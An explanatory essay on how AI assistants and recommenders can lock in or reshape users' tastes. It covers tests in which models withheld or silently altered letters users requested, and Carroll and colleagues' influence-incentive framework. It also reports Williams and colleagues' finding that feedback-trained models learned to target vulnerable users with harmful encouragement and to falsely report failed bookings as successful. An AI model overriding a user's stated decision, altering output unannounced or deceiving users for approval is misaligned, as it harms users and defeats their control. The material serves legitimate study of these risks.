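| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 45 | 3 of 4 | 0 / 0 / 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 of 45 | 9 of 26 | 0 / 1 / 14 |
| GLM-5 | 34 of 45 | 13 of 34 | 7 / 8 / 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 of 45 | 29 of 44 | 1 / 3 / 11 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 44 of 45 | 8 of 44 | 1 / 11 / 3 |
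| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the email) | 45 of 45 | 9 of 45 | 0 / 13 / 2 |

When the same requests about Alex came without the earlier conversation, the five models Yang tested this way wrote all 130 letters and announcements, so the conversation made the difference. With it, Claude usually withheld the letter and asked the user to explain or reconsider. Kimi wrote the letter more than half the time and otherwise usually refused outright. DeepSeek nearly always wrote something, but often added unrequested apologies or conciliatory language. In the board test, 36 of the 90 responses were emails announcing a pause or delay instead of the decision to stay private.

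How much of this was a fault is debatable. The executive reversed a position without explaining why, and a good human assistant might also have asked whether they were sure. Altering the letter is harder to defend, because the user may not notice.

A further experiment suggests that many people would not notice if an AI assistant changed their decision. Yang had 360 American adults imagine that they had invested $10,000 in a start-up. They worked with an AI assistant, whose replies were scripted, on a letter recommending the start-up to other investors. They then learned that the start-up's lead investor was withdrawing money, and told the assistant to write a letter cancelling their own investment. In one group of 60, the assistant wrote the cancellation, and 53 people sent it. In another group of 60, it wrote a letter that kept the investment pending, without pointing out the change. In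 that group, 45 people sent the altered letter, seven had it corrected and sent a cancellation, and eight sent nothing. People given the altered letter did not feel more strongly that the assistant had questioned their decision than people given the correct one.

When the assistant openly objected, between 47% and 60% of people sent a letter, depending on how it objected. The objections hindered people, but every letter they sent matched what the sender wanted.

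Some of the people who sent the altered letter may have been happy with it. The scenario had assigned them the decision to cancel, and even when the assistant obeyed, 43% later said they would rather suspend the investment than cancel it. But 11 of the 45 who sent the altered letter said they still wanted to cancel. The study also doesn't show what happens with stored memories, because each history took place within a single conversation or scenario. Letters about jobs and investments also differ from tastes, because a wrong letter contains a definite error.

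The equivalent of the altered letter would be if Ines asked for something demanding and the assistant recommended a mystery with a difficult style but a complete solution, and described it as demanding. She might finish it and quite enjoy it. The assistant would then have another tidy ending in its records, and even more reason to rely on the old note.

Following an earlier wish isn't always lock-in, because the person may have asked the assistant to hold them to it. Yang describes a programmer who told an assistant not to write complete code because they wanted to learn the project's design themselves. When they later asked for a complete piece of code, it declined, and they were delighted. Similarly, if Ines asks in January for help with demanding books, she may want the assistant to remind her of this in March, when she is tired and asks for something easy.

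### What an accurate description could do for her

If people often misunderstand their own reasons, an outside account could correct their mistakes as well as create new ones. *Self-Knowledge*, a review of research on why people fail to understand themselves, considers self-perception alongside introspection as a way to do better. Self-perception means working out what you are like from what you do. Ines can't remember every book she has started, but the assistant has a record of them. Suppose the record shows that she finished nearly every book with short chapters, whether or not it ended with a solution, and gave up on mysteries with long chapters even though they did. She might realise that she had been too tired for long chapters. She could then try the literary novels she had been avoiding, if they had short chapters.

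People can also get better at observing their own choices. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the choice blindness experiment, but had an interviewer guide some participants through describing in detail how they had made each choice. These participants detected 80% of the swaps. The method may help because people describe what happened before anyone asks them to justify it. Wilson and colleagues report that focusing on a feeling, without trying to explain it, doesn't disrupt people's attitudes the way analysing reasons does. An assistant might therefore learn more, and interfere less, by asking Ines how a book made her feel than by asking why she liked it.

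A changed self-image can also be welcome. Someone who hikes occasionally may be glad of an advert that makes them feel more outdoorsy and prompts them to go hiking. The resulting taste would count as their own under many philosophical tests, if they approved of the change and knew how it came about. Wilson and colleagues also accept that examining one's reasons can do good when the initial reaction is harmful, as with racial prejudice or a fear of public speaking.

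The benefits depend on Ines recognising a wrong description, even if she can edit the note. In Strandberg's experiments, people missed about half of the alterations to their own opinions. She may scrutinise a note even less if the assistant wrote it without being asked, as ChatGPT did with 96% of the memories that Dash and colleagues examined. Yang recommends that assistants treat their understanding of a user as provisional and let the current request take priority. Checking with the user has a drawback, however. When the scripted assistant merely asked whether people wanted its opinion before it wrote the cancellation, the share who sent the letter fell from 88% to 61%.

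The assistant could instead present its explanation as a guess and show Ines the evidence for it. It might tell her that she seems to like these books either for their endings or for their short chapters, list the ones she finished and the ones she gave up on, and suggest a book that has one feature without the other. If she reads it, she and the assistant will learn something about her reasons, though she may not enjoy it.

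## Why training for satisfaction can reward changing what people want

An assistant might suggest a book to learn why Ines likes the books she does. She may enjoy tonight's book less, but the assistant can then choose better ones for months. Training the assistant only on tonight's enjoyment doesn't reward this, but training it on a year's enjoyment does. Unfortunately, training on a year's enjoyment also rewards changing what she likes so that later books please her more.

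This kind of training usually uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that led to high total rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the horizon is the number of steps over which the training adds up rewards.

### Rewards that can change

Engineers normally describe such a problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that scores what happens. The reward function never changes. That suits chess, where winning is worth the same throughout the game, but Ines may score the same novel differently in January and December.

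*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version of the Markov decision process called a dynamic reward Markov decision process. It adds a set of "cognitive states" that the person can be in, each with its own reward function. An action can change the person's cognitive state as well as the outside world. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that someone in cognitive state θ gives to action a when it takes the world from state s to state s′.

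For Ines, θ could be her weights on resolution and novelty, and an action could be offering her a particular book. The notation lets us ask how Ines in January would rate the books the assistant plans to offer in December, and how she will rate them then.

A cognitive state includes beliefs, moods and biases as well as preferences, because existing methods for learning what people want tend to mix them together. If the assistant corrected Ines's mistaken belief about the ending of Book B and she then rated the book more highly, the framework could count this as a change in her reward function. Carroll and colleagues think it would be more reasonable to model beliefs separately, but they doubt that anyone can separate everything. The framework can therefore treat a pitch about a book and a change in how much Ines values novelty as the same kind of event.

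### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example concerns Bob and an AI system that can show him conspiracy theories. Each time the system does so, Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist or remains one. If it does nothing for a step, he returns to his former views. Bob's reward depends on what the system does and on which views he holds at the time:

| Bob's views | System does nothing | System pushes conspiracy theories |
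|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each step. He starts with his natural views, so the first push scores −100. Every later push scores +100, because by then he enjoys the material.

| Number of steps | Total if the system does nothing | Total if it pushes every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
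| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From three steps onwards, the best policy is to push Bob towards conspiracy theories. The system only has to learn that his ratings go up after a bad start. It can learn this without being asked to spread the theories or having an opinion about them.

Under the natural values Bob started with, ten pushes are worth −1,000 and doing nothing for ten steps is worth +100. Under his influenced values, ten pushes are worth +1,000 and doing nothing is worth −1,000. No policy is best under both sets of values, a situation that Carroll and colleagues call normatively ambiguous.

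Someone might object that the first push should have scored much worse than −100, because if Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his objection ought to grow with the number of years he would spend as one. Carroll and colleagues reply that the influenced Bob could raise his own numbers to protect the views he has come to hold, and the two could keep outbidding each other indefinitely. Adding their scores also assumes that a point of satisfaction means the same to both, which philosophers and economists dispute.

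Another of their examples shows the problem with this sum more clearly, because the two versions of the person agree. Before any push, the person scores doing nothing at 5 and a push at 0. Afterwards, they score doing nothing at 25 and a push at 20. Both versions would rather the system did nothing, but doing nothing also returns the person to the original state, where both scores are lower. Over ten steps, the system therefore gets 185 points by pushing nine times and stopping at the last step, compared with 50 for leaving the person alone. We could say that the person is happier this way, but we would be overruling both versions of them based on a comparison that neither has made.

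### Influence compared with doing nothing

Carroll and colleagues measure influence against a policy that always does nothing. A person's cognitive states may still change under this policy, and each possible course of change has some probability. A policy influences the person if it alters those probabilities. An objective has an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it influences the person.

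Bob keeps his natural views if the system does nothing. Maximising his satisfaction as he feels it, over three or more steps, therefore creates an influence incentive. If at least one of the best policies left his natural views unchanged, there would be no incentive by this definition, though training might still produce one that changes them.

The definition also covers side effects. Suppose an objective rewards a system only for behaving as randomly as possible. If random behaviour happened to change people's preferences, the objective would have an influence incentive, even though the system got no reward for changing them. Some other researchers count only cases in which the system gains reward through the change. The broader definition seems more useful for protecting people, since Ines's taste changes just as much when this is a by-product, but it is less useful for deciding whether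 a system is manipulating her.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing can be hard to define in practice. For Ines, it might mean having no assistant, one that answers questions but never recommends anything, or one that lists books alphabetically. She might develop a slightly different taste in each case, so the assistant's influence would depend on which case we compared it with.

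### When changing someone pays for itself

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result about satisfaction as people feel it. It applies to situations with finitely many states and no randomness, in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and can move from the first to the second but not back. Suppose some policy can achieve a higher long-run average reward after the change than any policy can without it. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises total reward will change the person's preferences, because reward is lost only until the change is complete, while the gain continues at every later step.

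Suppose Ines reads one book a month, and treat her scores in the worked example as satisfaction. With her January weights, a detective story like Book A gives her 2.0 and a strange novel like Book B gives her 0.9. But if three months of novels like Book B permanently raise her weight on novelty to 2, each one after that gives her 2.4.

| Horizon | Book A every month | Strange novels every month |
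|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12.0 | 9.9 |
| 11 months | 22.0 | 21.9 |
| 12 months | 24.0 | 24.3 |
| 24 months | 48.0 | 53.1 |

The best policy is to leave her taste alone if the company trains the assistant on eleven-month totals, but to change it if the company trains on the whole year. The extra satisfaction is only 0.4 a month, and over a longer period an even smaller gain would be enough to make changing her taste the best policy.

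Real tastes may not meet the theorem's conditions. People can change back, for example, and they get tired of things. The theorem also concerns the best possible policy, which real training may never find. Still, it shows that a company can create an influence incentive without bad intentions or an odd choice of reward, as long as a person's tastes can change into ones that are easier to satisfy and the horizon is long enough.

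### Why a shorter horizon is not a cure

These results suggest shortening the horizon as an obvious remedy. A system that planned only two steps ahead would leave Bob alone. Some kinds of influence also take many steps, so software can't learn them if its training ends too soon.

The paper's counterexample is clickbait. A recommender can show someone ordinary news or a misleading headline. The headline gets more engagement at first, but the reader becomes disillusioned with the recommendations and engages less afterwards. A system with a longer horizon will avoid the headline because its total includes that later loss. A system that optimises only for the next step will choose it, and shortening the horizon cannot prevent this because one step is already the minimum.

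Carroll and colleagues mention that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They also describe a hypothetical recommender that stops using clickbait when given a longer horizon, but then learns to make people addicted. A longer horizon can therefore remove one form of influence while rewarding another, so a designer would have to know which forms are possible in a particular service.

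A system's horizon is not always obvious. Suppose a recommender chooses one video at a time, picking the one it predicts will lead to the longest session, then updates its predictions based on what happens. Session length also depends on the later videos, so each update reflects how the system now chooses them, and the next choice builds on that update. Carroll and colleagues argue that, with accurate enough predictions, repeating this process leads to the same policy as explicit long-horizon training. An engineer might sincerely call the system short-sighted because it never plans more than one video ahead. By the same reasoning, if an assistant chose tonight's book by how likely Ines was to renew her subscription next January, its effective horizon could be a year.

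### Whose preferences should count

Instead of adjusting the horizon, designers can change which version of the person does the scoring. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | What the system maximises | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Satisfaction at each step, by the preferences the person has then | Rewards making people easier to satisfy, as with Bob |
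| Final reward | Satisfaction with every step, by the preferences the person ends up with | Ignores earlier objections, so pushing Bob pays even over one step |
| Initial reward | Satisfaction with every step, by the preferences the person starts with | Can lock those preferences in, or make the person miserable in order to satisfy them |
| Natural shifts reward | Satisfaction by the preferences the person would have had at each step without the system | Gives no credit for helping people improve on their natural course, and can still reward influence |
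| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave preferences on their natural course | May leave the system able to do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | Satisfaction with the next step only | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Satisfaction by one set of preferences that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and the system may still move the person away from it |
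| ParetoUD | Outcomes that every reachable version of the person finds at least as good as inaction | May allow only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues match some of these objectives to existing practice, with simplifications. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning come closest to real-time reward, because people click according to what they want at that moment. Standard training of language models on human ratings resembles final reward, because raters judge a response after reading it, so a response that flatters or misleads them can score well.

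A system that uses only people's initial preferences can still be rewarded for influencing what they want, even though it never consults their later preferences. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it earns the most reward by keeping him one, and by pushing him back if he returns to his former views. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every year might not help, because the system would have kept him a conspiracy theorist in the meantime. The same paper gives a more everyday example, in which a therapy chatbot learns what a patient called Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and goes on encouraging them.

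Judging outcomes by someone's initial preferences can also lead a system to change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His AI assistant can motivate him to become one, but he then hates it and scores every further step −10. An assistant that judged every step by his original ambition would keep him writing poetry indefinitely.

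Carroll and colleagues proposed the last objective in the table themselves. UD stands for "unambiguously desirable", which means that the policy must be at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that it could not improve by one set of preferences without making it worse by another. This rules out any attempt to influence Bob, because his natural self would object. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every version of Taylor thinks that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career.

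The rule would allow some changes to Ines's taste too. Suppose she would read detective stories like Book A if the assistant did nothing, and can only have her January or her December weights. Book B fails because it scores 0.9 by her January weights, while Book A scores 2.0. A very strange mystery that still explained the whole crime would pass, because it scores 2.5 by her January weights and 4.0 by her December weights. The assistant could offer it even if reading it raised her weight on novelty. But a real reader could develop many different tastes, and each additional one might score a book below what the reader would otherwise have read, which would rule it out.

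Each of the eight objectives either rewards influence that seems objectionable in at least one of the paper's examples or prevents the system from doing much that is useful.

### The same numbers in a different story

In another example from the paper, Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which energises her. While tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. Once energised, she does, even at times when she is tired and doesn't want it.

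Diana's rewards are the same as Bob's. While tired, she gives doing nothing +10 and a nudge −100. Once energised, she gives doing nothing −100 and a nudge +100. She also moves between the two states exactly as he does. An objective that depends only on these numbers must therefore give the same result for both of them. Nudging both would get Diana to exercise but turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, while nudging neither would protect Bob but leave Diana on the couch. Many people would want to protect Bob and at least consider nudging Diana, but to treat the two differently they would have to use information that the formal description doesn't contain.

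One reply is that the description leaves out important facts, such as that Bob's new beliefs are false and that exercise is good for Diana's health. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends on an incomplete description, but they doubt that engineers could ever collect all the morally relevant information for a system that influences people in as many ways as a social network does. The reply also seems weaker for tastes, which can change without any false belief.

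Ines might give the same novels the same monthly ratings whether she had asked for help with demanding books or the publisher had planned the change. Carroll and colleagues recognise a similar gap in their framework. Its reward functions score actions and cannot directly score a change from one set of preferences to another, so they express second-order preferences only indirectly.

One could instead treat a person's preferences as part of the state of the world and go back to a single, fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues prove that this is always possible once somebody has chosen an objective, if the state also records the full history. This approach does not help choose the objective, which is where Bob and Diana differ.

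### A simulated recommender

The Bob and Diana examples are small enough to solve with arithmetic. An earlier study, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), tested whether training would find a similar strategy in a more complicated setting. It simulated people choosing items from lists. Each person's taste and each item was represented as a direction, and engagement was measured by how well the two matched. After each list, the simulated people shifted their tastes towards ones the recommender seemed likely to satisfy, while giving some weight to the tastes they already had.

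The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise it over a long horizon. They then trained both kinds again with a penalty for changing people's tastes. Since nobody can list every harmful change, they chose two "safe shifts" that they were prepared to trust, and penalised the systems for departing from them. One was no change at all. The other was the change that would occur if a recommender offered items at random, which they used as a rough substitute for having no recommender.

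| How well the chosen items suited | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Short-sighted, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Tastes people would have had with random lists | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long horizon raised engagement from 5.71 to 7.49, but the value of what people chose, judged by their initial tastes, fell from 1.99 to −0.08. The long-horizon system moved most of them towards the same small range of tastes. The short-horizon system moved people in the same direction, though less far, so a short horizon did not prevent the effect here either.

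With the penalty, the long-horizon system scored 6.21 by initial tastes and 5.28 for engagement. Carroll and colleagues describe the drop in engagement as slight, but 5.28 is about 30% less than 7.49, and a company that earns money from engagement might not consider that slight. The penalised system's training directly rewarded it for doing well on the other two measures, which makes its improvement on them less surprising.

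The study used simulated people, and the researchers deliberately created a situation in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to influence them. They made people with certain tastes more predictable, which allowed a recommender to get more engagement from them. The study therefore shows that training can find a strategy of changing people's tastes if such a strategy exists. It does not show how often one exists in real services, and the field experiments described earlier have not settled that question.

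A real company could not look up its customers' true tastes to calculate a penalty, so Carroll and colleagues trained a model to infer tastes from 7,500 simulated histories, using only the lists people saw and the items they chose. The model also predicted how a new recommender would change those tastes. The researchers had to assume that they knew how tastes lead to choices. The model overestimated how well the unpenalised long-horizon system would score by people's initial tastes, giving 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08, but it correctly ranked the penalised system higher. A company can therefore use a user model to avoid changing people as well as to change them.

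The choice of safe shifts matters as much as the accuracy of the model. Penalising any departure from Ines's January taste would discourage the assistant from helping her with demanding books, even if she asked for that help. Comparing her with someone who reads books at random is not much better, because nobody chooses novels that way. Carroll and colleagues recognise that safe shifts will leave out many harmless changes and present the penalty as a cautious starting point.

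### Language models trained on users' approval

A language model can write whatever earns approval, rather than choosing from a list as a recommender does. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers train a language model on its users' ratings. They mostly used Llama 3 8B, a small, now old model, and had another language model play the users and rate each conversation. In each of several rounds of training, they treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.

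In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. The model learned to encourage them. In another, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the failure, and the model learned to claim that the bookings had succeeded. In the remaining settings, it learned to agree with extreme political views and to leave out the dangers when it advised people who were undecided about something risky, such as gambling.

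The researchers then made most of the therapy users respond well to honest advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them while behaving properly with everyone else. It could tell the two groups apart because each conversation began with a profile labelled "AI Memory", which listed the user's history, patterns of thought and character traits. One profile described an IT manager who believed he needed cigarettes to cope with stress at work and feared losing his edge if he gave up, which is close to a record of why he smoked. It also described him as following suggestions without question.

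Further tests showed that the model did not need these details, only some clue that predicted a user's approval. In one, the profiles of vulnerable and other users differed only in their favourite colour, and the model learned to target the vulnerable ones faster than before. In another, the model started with identical information about both groups and had to infer each user's type during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

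Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding conventional safety examples did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task it made the trained model switch from lying to talking users out of their trips, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't change after the harmful training.

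This is strong evidence that training can teach a model to treat people differently according to what they will approve of, but weaker evidence that it can teach a model to change what they want. The therapy users already felt the temptation that the model encouraged. The undecided users are closer to an example of changed wants, since the model made them more likely to act, but the simulation rewarded the model for this by giving users who acted an unrealistically good experience. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no clear increase in harm. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result does not count for or against the theorem about long horizons.

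### What later work has changed

Sycophancy is the best-known sign that something similar happens outside simulations. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) calls it a predictable result of rewarding short-term approval. Its reasoning is that people prefer agreeable answers, so training on their preferences produces agreeable models. The paper also mentions that OpenAI withdrew updates that had made its models too flattering.

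*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker preference for agreement than this account suggests. In three collections of human judgments, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but in all three the answers were most often equally agreeable. Part of the preference was reasonable, because it occurred where the user was right. The collections differed most on invalid claims about morality or relationships. In one, people favoured agreement with such claims by 23.4 points, while in another they slightly favoured disagreement.

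These figures are consistent with Williams and colleagues' results, in which a few users who rewarded bad behaviour were enough for a model to learn it. They suggest that sycophancy depends heavily on whose ratings a developer collects, and that ratings may not be its only source. Developers also train models with automated judges, which are language models that score answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with criteria that stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than a model trained with criteria that played those values down. The researchers had deliberately chosen values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) offers similar evidence, since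 warmth training did more harm when a prompt included something the user believed (10.98 percentage points) than when it did not (7.60).

Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models test messages from invented people, written to elicit agreement. Placing the matching person's profile directly before a message had the largest effect they measured, increasing inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. An earlier conversation with a different person also increased it, while a long, unrelated analysis slightly reduced it, so the length of the added text was not the cause.

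This supports the worry that models use information about people to please them, but it doesn't test whether training rewards them for doing so. The models may have learned to agree with people they have information about because raters rewarded it, or because ordinary human writing contains the same pattern. These studies also measured agreement only within a conversation. None of them trained a model on real people's satisfaction over months and then checked whether those people's tastes had changed, so the argument that training for long-term satisfaction can reward changing what people want still rests on theory and simulation.

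### What a record of reasons adds

None of these studies compared systems that record people's reasons with systems that don't. The discussion below is therefore inference from the framework and the worked example.

The incentive to influence people comes from what the company rewards and from the fact that people can change, not from a record of their reasons. The simulated recommender had no such record, and Williams and colleagues' model could target people by their favourite colour. But knowing someone's reasons could make that person easier to change, and therefore make influencing them worthwhile over a shorter horizon.

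In the earlier calculation, the assistant spent three months giving Ines strange novels that she scored at 0.9. An assistant that models why she likes books can use her interest in endings to choose better novels for those months. Suppose it finds three that are just as strange but explain most of the crime, with a resolution of 0.6. Each scores 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7 by her January weights. If they raise her weight on novelty just as well, and she then moves on to books like Book B, her scores total 12.3 over six months, compared with 12.0 for detective stories. Changing her taste then produces a higher total within six months instead of twelve. She would also have less reason to complain, so she might be less likely to notice the change.

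An assistant without the note might find the same three novels by trial and error on thousands of readers. The note would help most with someone new, because a reason for liking something can suggest what would work on a reader unlike anyone in the training data. A favourite colour is useful only if it predicted approval among the people in that data. Williams and colleagues think paid raters are harder to exploit because the model usually knows nothing about them individually, but an assistant with a note on each user does not have that limitation.

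The same note could make a penalty more precise. A company that stores only which books Ines accepted has to infer her old taste from those choices, as the researchers did in the simulation. If it kept a dated record of her reasons and how much each mattered, it could score a planned year of reading by both her January and December weights, and see that the strange novels suited only her December taste. The company would still have to accept less engagement, and the recorded reasons would have to be right. If Ines actually reads detective stories for their short chapters, a penalty that protected her liking for solved endings would not apply when the assistant got her used to long chapters.

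## Candidate lines between serving a taste and manufacturing one

A company that wanted its assistant to change Ines's taste only in acceptable ways would have to say which ways are acceptable. Almost any criterion would permit the demanding books she asked for and forbid a year of reading planned for a publisher's benefit. It is harder to tell whether the same criterion would give sensible results in other cases.

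### Five cases and six tests

1. The good match: Ines wants something to read tonight. The assistant finds a detective story that fits its note and describes it plainly.
2. The sponsored pitch: A publisher pays the operator to promote Book B, the experimental mystery. The assistant tells Ines, truthfully, that the last chapter explains most of the crime, because the note suggests that this will persuade her. It doesn't mention the payment.
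3. The requested change: Ines asks for help in enjoying more demanding novels. After a year of suggestions, she enjoys them.
4. The cheap serial: The company owns a long series of crime stories on which it pays no royalties. Ines finds them flat in January. Without asking her, the assistant puts a few more of them on her list each month, and by December she prefers them and says she is glad to have found them.
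5. The narrowing: The assistant never promotes anything, but it shows Ines only books that it confidently predicts she will accept. After a year she has lost interest in everything except tidy detective stories.

In all five cases, Ines can read the note, correct it or delete it. The assistant never tells her anything false.

Most people would accept the good match and the requested change, and object to the cheap serial. They would probably disagree about the sponsored pitch and the narrowing. A useful criterion should get the easy cases right and help us think about the other two, although a very good one might persuade us that one of our first reactions was wrong.

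The table applies six tests to the cases. A "yes" counts in favour of the influence.

| Test | Good match | Sponsored pitch | Requested change | Cheap serial | Narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the assistant's objective serve her interest? | Yes | No | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Would her earlier and later selves both approve? | Yes | Disputed | Yes, if her wish to change counts | No | Yes |
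| Did she consent beforehand to the change and the method? | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | No, though she accepted each book |
| Would the influence survive full disclosure? | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Probably |
| Does her taste stay close to the baseline? | Yes | Yes | No | No | Disputed |
| Can she inspect, contest and reverse the influence? | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |

No row matches all three of the easy judgements and also settles the other two cases.

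### Whose interest the assistant serves

*An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* describes systems whose reward depends on what their users do. Such systems benefit by steering people towards the outcomes that earn the most reward, whether or not those outcomes are good for the people. This explains what is wrong with the cheap serial without a theory of taste. The company chose the stories because it pays no royalties on them, and it would have chosen them for any reader who could learn to like them. An investigator could learn this from the company's instructions and training objective, without working out what Ines really wants.

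A more sensible test is whether the operator gains by recommending one book over another. Requiring an operator with no interest of its own would rule out every bookseller, since they all want to make money. A shop that earns the same on every sale does best by finding Ines something she likes. The operator in the sponsored pitch earns more from Book B, so the pitch fails the test even if Ines enjoys the book.

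The result for the narrowing is disputed because the assistant's objective is to have its recommendations accepted. The company could say that people accept what they like, so the objective serves them. Zhou, Chen and He (2026) disagree in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, arguing that predicting more accurately what a user will accept does not by itself make a personalised system better, and that personalisation has to stay subordinate to the user's privacy, autonomy and control. Over a year, acceptance is a poor measure of what is good for Ines, since she can accept every book and still end up with a smaller range of things to enjoy.

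Good intentions are not enough, however. Suppose a charity runs the assistant, takes no money from anyone, and is convinced that Ines would live better with poetry than with crime. It slips more poems into her list each month until she prefers them. Its objective serves only her interest, but many people would object to this more strongly than to the sponsored pitch. Sunstein's *Liberal AI* defends AI "choice engines", which help consumers choose well, and warns that self-interested or badly informed people might take control of them. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that the greatest danger of such an engine is that it works. The charity's assistant is an example, since it has no greedy owner and does exactly what its designers hoped.

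A defender of the test could answer that the charity served its own idea of Ines's interest instead of Ines's own idea. But then we need to know what counts as her idea, and when to ask her.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein faced this problem in *Nudge*, their 2008 book on steering people's choices without removing any options. They wanted nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) explains that the aim is people's welfare, and that their own judgements are a good but imperfect test of it.

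The standard works well when people already know what they want. In one of Sunstein's examples, Luke wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages. In another, Ted wishes he could stop smoking, and gruesome pictures on cigarette packets get him to quit. Both men wanted the result beforehand and are glad of it afterwards. The good match is like Luke's case, and the requested change is like Ted's.

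Gretchen's case is harder. She eats high-calorie meals in her employer's cafeteria, knows what is in them and likes them a lot. When her employer moves the salads and fruit to the most visible places, she starts choosing those and likes them a lot too. Sunstein also describes Mary, who prefers whichever health insurance plan she is automatically enrolled in, whether it is cheap or expensive. Mary will say she is better off whichever plan the designer makes the default.

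The cheap serial has the same structure, since the year Ines approves of in December also produced her approval. Sunstein replies that the standard still rules some things out. If Gretchen had hated the salad, the new layout would have failed. When people would approve of any of several outcomes, he suggests examining their welfare directly or finding out what informed people actively choose. He concedes that it may not be entirely comforting if a nudge passes because it changed the preferences of the people it targeted, and recalls the end of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where Winston Smith loves Big Brother.

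His suggestions help more with Gretchen's salad than with Ines's novels, because a doctor can measure whether Gretchen's health has improved. We could measure how well Ines sleeps and whether she still looks forward to reading, but no measurement would settle how much a plot's originality should matter to her. We could learn about a typical reader from what other informed readers choose, but Ines may not be typical.

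The economist Robert Sugden (2016) makes a more basic objection, that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of their standard. One covers many nudges but no longer rejects paternalism, while the other gives substance to the claim that people want what they are nudged towards but covers far fewer cases. In *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, Sugden (2017) adds that nudges often work by changing the context of a choice without permanently changing the person's preferences.

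He uses Sunstein's example of Thomas, who is deciding whether to have an operation. If the doctor emphasises what Thomas would lose without it, he agrees and feels sure he is right. But just before surgery, he might read a medical website that emphasises the risks and wish he had refused. Thomas's judgement depends on the context, so we can't use it to decide which context he should choose in.

Sugden thinks psychology gives us no grounds for believing that people have stable underlying preferences, which they would reveal if they were fully informed and free of bias. Hausman, in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, likewise argues that using these "purified" preferences as the standard contradicts the finding of behavioural economics that people have no stable ranking of their options.

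Sugden's objection suggests a practical check on the cheap serial. Ines gave her approval in December, when her list was full of serials. Somebody could ask her again after she had spent a fortnight reading novels borrowed from a colleague. If she then found the serials flat, her approval had depended on the context. If she still preferred them, her taste had probably changed, at least for now. That would show that her approval was stable, but not whether the company had been entitled to produce it.

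### Asking both the earlier and the later self

One response is to consult Ines before the change as well as after it. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* is about which values should guide a decision that may change those values, such as becoming a parent. Requiring approval under both the old and new values avoids having to choose between them. The cheap serial fails this test because Ines disliked the stories in January, however satisfied she is in December. The best reason to adopt the test is that it protects against approval that a company has manufactured.

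The result for the sponsored pitch depends on what else Ines might have read. She would be pleased with Book B if she had nothing else to read, but she would rank it below Book A both before and after the pitch. For the requested change, the result depends on what we count as approval. In January Ines doesn't much like strange novels, but she has asked for them because she wants to become a different reader. The test gives the intuitive result only if her wish to change outweighs her dislike of the books.

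The narrowing is a harder case because both selves approve of it: Ines liked tidy detective stories in January and likes them even more in December. The reader she would have become if she had come across other books is the one with grounds for complaint. Carroll and colleagues' stricter rule might include this reader, because it takes into account every self that a person could become.

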